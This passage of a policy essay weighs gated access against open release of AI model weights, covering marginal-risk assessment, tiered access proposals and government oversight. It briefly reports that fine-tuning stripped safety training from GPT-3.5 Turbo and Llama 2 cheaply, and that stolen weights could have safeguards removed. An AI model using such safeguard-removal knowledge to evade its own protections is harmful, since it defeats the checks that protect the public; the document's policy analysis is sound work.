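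Such tests do not show whether the gate works. Measuring that requires refusal and error rates, which OpenAI never published for GPT-3. Companies could publish these figures without making their models easier to misuse, so safety is a weak reason to keep the figures private.

### Who gets to decide

Gated access also gives the developer power. Kapoor and colleagues object that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do, even as people increasingly rely on such models for information and communication. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, one flaw can affect them all. Open models let people adjust a model's behaviour to their own needs, and they give smaller companies a chance to compete.

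Shevlane replies that handing out copies does not distribute power as evenly as it seems to. He borrows the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom and a power. Someone who downloads a model is free to use it as they like but has no power over how others use it. If a stranger uses the model to harass them, their own copy is little help. Real democratic control would mean people decide together on rules for everyone.

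He also doubts that the weak benefit most from free access. When anyone can buy handcuffs, the police benefit most because they have the legal authority to arrest people. Likewise, an employee cannot put the boss under AI surveillance. This comparison is convincing for surveillance, but less so for uses that require no authority over anyone, such as a small hospital searching its medical records or a programmer in a poor country getting help with code.

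Structured access gives developers power before the public oversight that would make it fair is in place. Shevlane's suggestions include government standards and a neutral third party that decides which uses to allow. He also imagines a shared platform, a "GitHub for structured access", that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who can use them. This would particularly help universities that cannot afford to run their own secure service.

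The American restrictions of 2026 show that government involvement is not enough. Applicants for GPT-5.6 Sol had no clear criteria, and power became more concentrated because either the company or the government could now refuse them. Published criteria and a right of appeal would address much of this objection, but not the view that nobody should have to ask permission to use a model.

### How to measure marginal risk

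Shevlane's argument needs a way to decide which models are dangerous enough to gate. Kapoor and colleagues propose judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the deliberate misuse they add to what is already possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. For phishing emails, they might look like this:

1. Specify the threat: a criminal uses a downloaded model to write emails that trick people into revealing passwords.
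2. Estimate the existing risk: criminals already write such emails by hand or with other tools.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as spam filters and two-step logins.
4. Look for evidence of added risk: does the model make the emails cheaper or more successful?
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues used the method to review research on seven common kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons. They found that most studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. This means that the evidence was poor in early 2024, not that open models were safe.

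Both sides can argue from how much risk a release adds. Supporters of open release say that publishing a model adds little risk if people can already get something similar, as EleutherAI argued about GPT-3. Supporters of gating say that publishing the first model with a new ability adds a lot. Both can be right about different models, or about the same model at different times.

The answer also depends on what counts as already available. Suppose only vetted organisations can use a model that is very good at hacking, and another developer wants to publish the weights of an equally good one. A criminal who could not get the first model could download the second, so publication could add risk even though the ability already exists. The new model should therefore be compared with what the likely attacker can already use, including any safeguards that come with it.

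Small risks also accumulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that each release can seem acceptable even when the total increase in risk is not. If ten releases each raise the risk by 5% over the previous one, the risk ends up about 63% higher. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly review the cumulative trend and adjust their release standards. Comparing every model with those available on a fixed date, as well as with the latest competitor, would make this gradual increase easier to notice.

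### When other models are open

Gating one model achieves little if an attacker can download another that is just as good. This objection is strong for ordinary tasks such as writing spam, which many open models do well. It is weaker for new abilities, because open models take time to acquire them. AISI found that open models lagged by four to seven months in hacking, but cautioned that this did not predict whether they would match the sudden improvement that came with Mythos Preview.

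The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. It did better than any earlier open-weight model, though it was still far behind the best American models. But by September Anthropic considered GLM-5.3 a rival to Mythos, so the gate on Mythos delayed access to such abilities by only months.

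The delay could also end suddenly if someone stole the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no such theft had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, but AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A thief would get one of the strongest models and could remove its safeguards. Vetting customers does not reduce this risk, so a company that relies on structured access also has to spend heavily on security.

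### OpenAI's advice to the American government

In March 2024 OpenAI described its release decisions to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency studying whether to restrict open weights. It said it had published the full GPT-2 after seeing no significant misuse of the smaller versions, and had then sold GPT-3 through an API to earn money and to be able to respond to misuse. OpenAI did not mention that other groups had copied GPT-2 before it published the full model. This omission makes its decision seem more based on careful observation than it was.

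OpenAI said that both open weights and APIs had a place. Its best evidence for APIs was that, with Microsoft's help, it had cut off state-backed hackers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The hackers may have turned to other tools, but they lost access to the best models available at the time.

OpenAI was much less alarming about catastrophic risks. It had tested whether GPT-4 helped people create biological threats and found no significant marginal risk. It did not rate even its most capable models as especially risky, and said that the lack of safeguards around open models therefore had limited consequences for now. By its own assessment, catastrophic risk was not yet a good reason to keep GPT-4's weights private. Ordinary misuse and commercial interest were more plausible reasons.

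OpenAI recommended that developers assess catastrophic risks for models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. It said tests of open models should include fine-tuning by someone trying to make them more harmful. It wanted to exempt cheaper models because the tests could take up much of a small developer's budget.

It also expected today's most advanced abilities to spread widely eventually, so it advised using the time before then to prepare. For example, companies could give operators of critical infrastructure early access to models that are good at hacking. OpenAI compared this to responsible disclosure in computer security, a comparison EFF had rejected for GPT-2 because nobody was working on a fix. The comparison suits Mythos much better, because software companies can repair the flaws the model finds.

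On 30 July, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government not restrict the open-weight models then available, but monitor the risks and be ready to act. It also recognised that, if the government waited, evidence for a restriction might appear only after models with dangerous abilities had been released. The recommendation was reasonable given how little evidence there was in 2024, but it offers little guidance on the much stronger models of 2026.

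### Does restriction make people less safe?

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models can move risks to places where nobody monitors them. The argument starts from the unequal distribution of computing power. The United States has about three quarters of the world's capacity in large AI computing clusters, and China has about 15%. Most countries cannot train a leading model, but they can run a smaller open one on ordinary servers and adapt it to their needs. Without open models, these countries would have to send their data to foreign companies, rely on unofficial copies or use providers not subject to Western rules.

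The figures on computing power are good evidence of dependence. The evidence that restriction moves people to less supervised models is more indirect. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. This shows that people get round bans at work, but the tools were already public. Gomes also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips out of the United States, but that case concerns hardware and does not show how many users leave a gated model for an unsupervised one. The move of some AI Dungeon players to NovelAI is closer to what Gomes describes, though nobody measured how much misuse moved with them.

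Gomes also points out that a closed model's safeguards can be removed. Researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. But as Toh and Jain note, a company that hosts the model can detect such an attack and cut off the customer. The attack is a reason for developers to supervise fine-tuning closely, but it doesn't show that hosting makes no difference.

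Gomes would build checks into the chips that run AI. The chips would record large training runs and report regularly to an oversight body. The most capable models would run only on approved installations, and nobody could copy them without authorisation. This last rule would restore a form of gating, but chips and regulators would control access instead of the developer. Older chips would escape the checks for years. Gomes also acknowledges that governments could abuse the system to shut down computing they dislike, so the proposal would require several parties to agree before anyone could disable a chip.

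Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, so the disagreement with Shevlane is smaller than the title suggests. Shevlane also wants gated access to be part of a wider system of rules, and a subsidised, supervised service for poorer countries would meet some of Gomes's concerns about dependence.

### Matching access to danger

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers open their models as far as they can show is safe. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded an agreed threshold but was valuable for science, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved users. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to help set the thresholds, so that one company does not publish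 what another considers too dangerous.

Toh and Jain's proposal, called MAIAM, is more formal and gives regulators more authority.

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| AI for Exploration | Research and development | Users whose checks become stricter as capability rises | Open or restricted |
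| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations | Not public |

Regulators would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the field it is used in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

For example, a moderately capable system might rate 2 on everything except autonomy. If it could act on its own for long periods, it would rate 3 on autonomy, and only vetted organisations could use it. This rule is cautious because three good ratings cannot make up for a bad fourth one.

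MAIAM rests on solid evidence that safety training is easy to remove. Researchers removed it from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, so tests of a published model reveal little about altered copies. The evidence does not show how much harm those copies do, or that regulators would be good at rating systems. Toh and Jain draw a curve on which access narrows as capability rises, but only as an illustration. Someone would still have to decide how quickly to restrict access, which depends on how much risk they are willing to accept. Toh and Jain admit that their system would concentrate capability in fewer hands and that some countries would not take part.

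A developer can also gate a model before releasing it openly. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the open-weight developer Z.ai, describe how the company did this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, and then others got access, including through an API. Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, recommends no particular policy. It says the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. It also says developers should test models for dangers before publishing weights, including with the safeguards removed. It identifies whether such safeguards stop real attackers as one of the main gaps in the evidence.

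### Disagreements about facts and about power

Some of these disputes are about facts that better data could settle. A rough estimate of the misuse a gate prevents is

prevented misuse = M × h × s

where M is the number of months until an equally good model is available without a gate, h is the number of harmful uses a month that open release would cause, and s is the share of them that the gate stops. If open release would cause 100 harmful uses a month and the gate stopped 60% of them, it would prevent 1,980 over 33 months, about the longest estimate of GPT-3's lead. Over six months it would prevent only 360. But if the newer model caused 5.5 times as much misuse a month, six months of gating would prevent just as much as 33 months did before. A short delay can therefore be worth having if the model is dangerous enough.

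Researchers have measured M fairly well. They know much less about h and s, because nobody can see how people use downloaded models and companies publish little about the misuse they catch or miss. The estimate also leaves out the useful work a gate prevents and what defenders do with the extra time. People who expect little misuse can therefore find support in the current evidence, as can those who expect a lot.

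People who agree on the facts can still disagree about how careful to be. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biology, from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without expert help, but RAND was much more worried about how soon that might change. *Beyond the Binary* itself favours acting before there is clear evidence of harm, while NTIA preferred to wait.

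Other disagreements are about who should hold power, and no measurement of misuse would resolve them. Even if everyone agreed that a gate stopped 90% of misuse for a year, some people would still object to a company in San Francisco deciding what a researcher in Brazil may use. Others would prefer that to giving every criminal the same tool. How long the gate lasts also matters. A Brazilian hospital might accept a six-month wait for a model that can break into computers, but not a permanent arrangement in which a foreign company could cut off the software it uses to treat patients.
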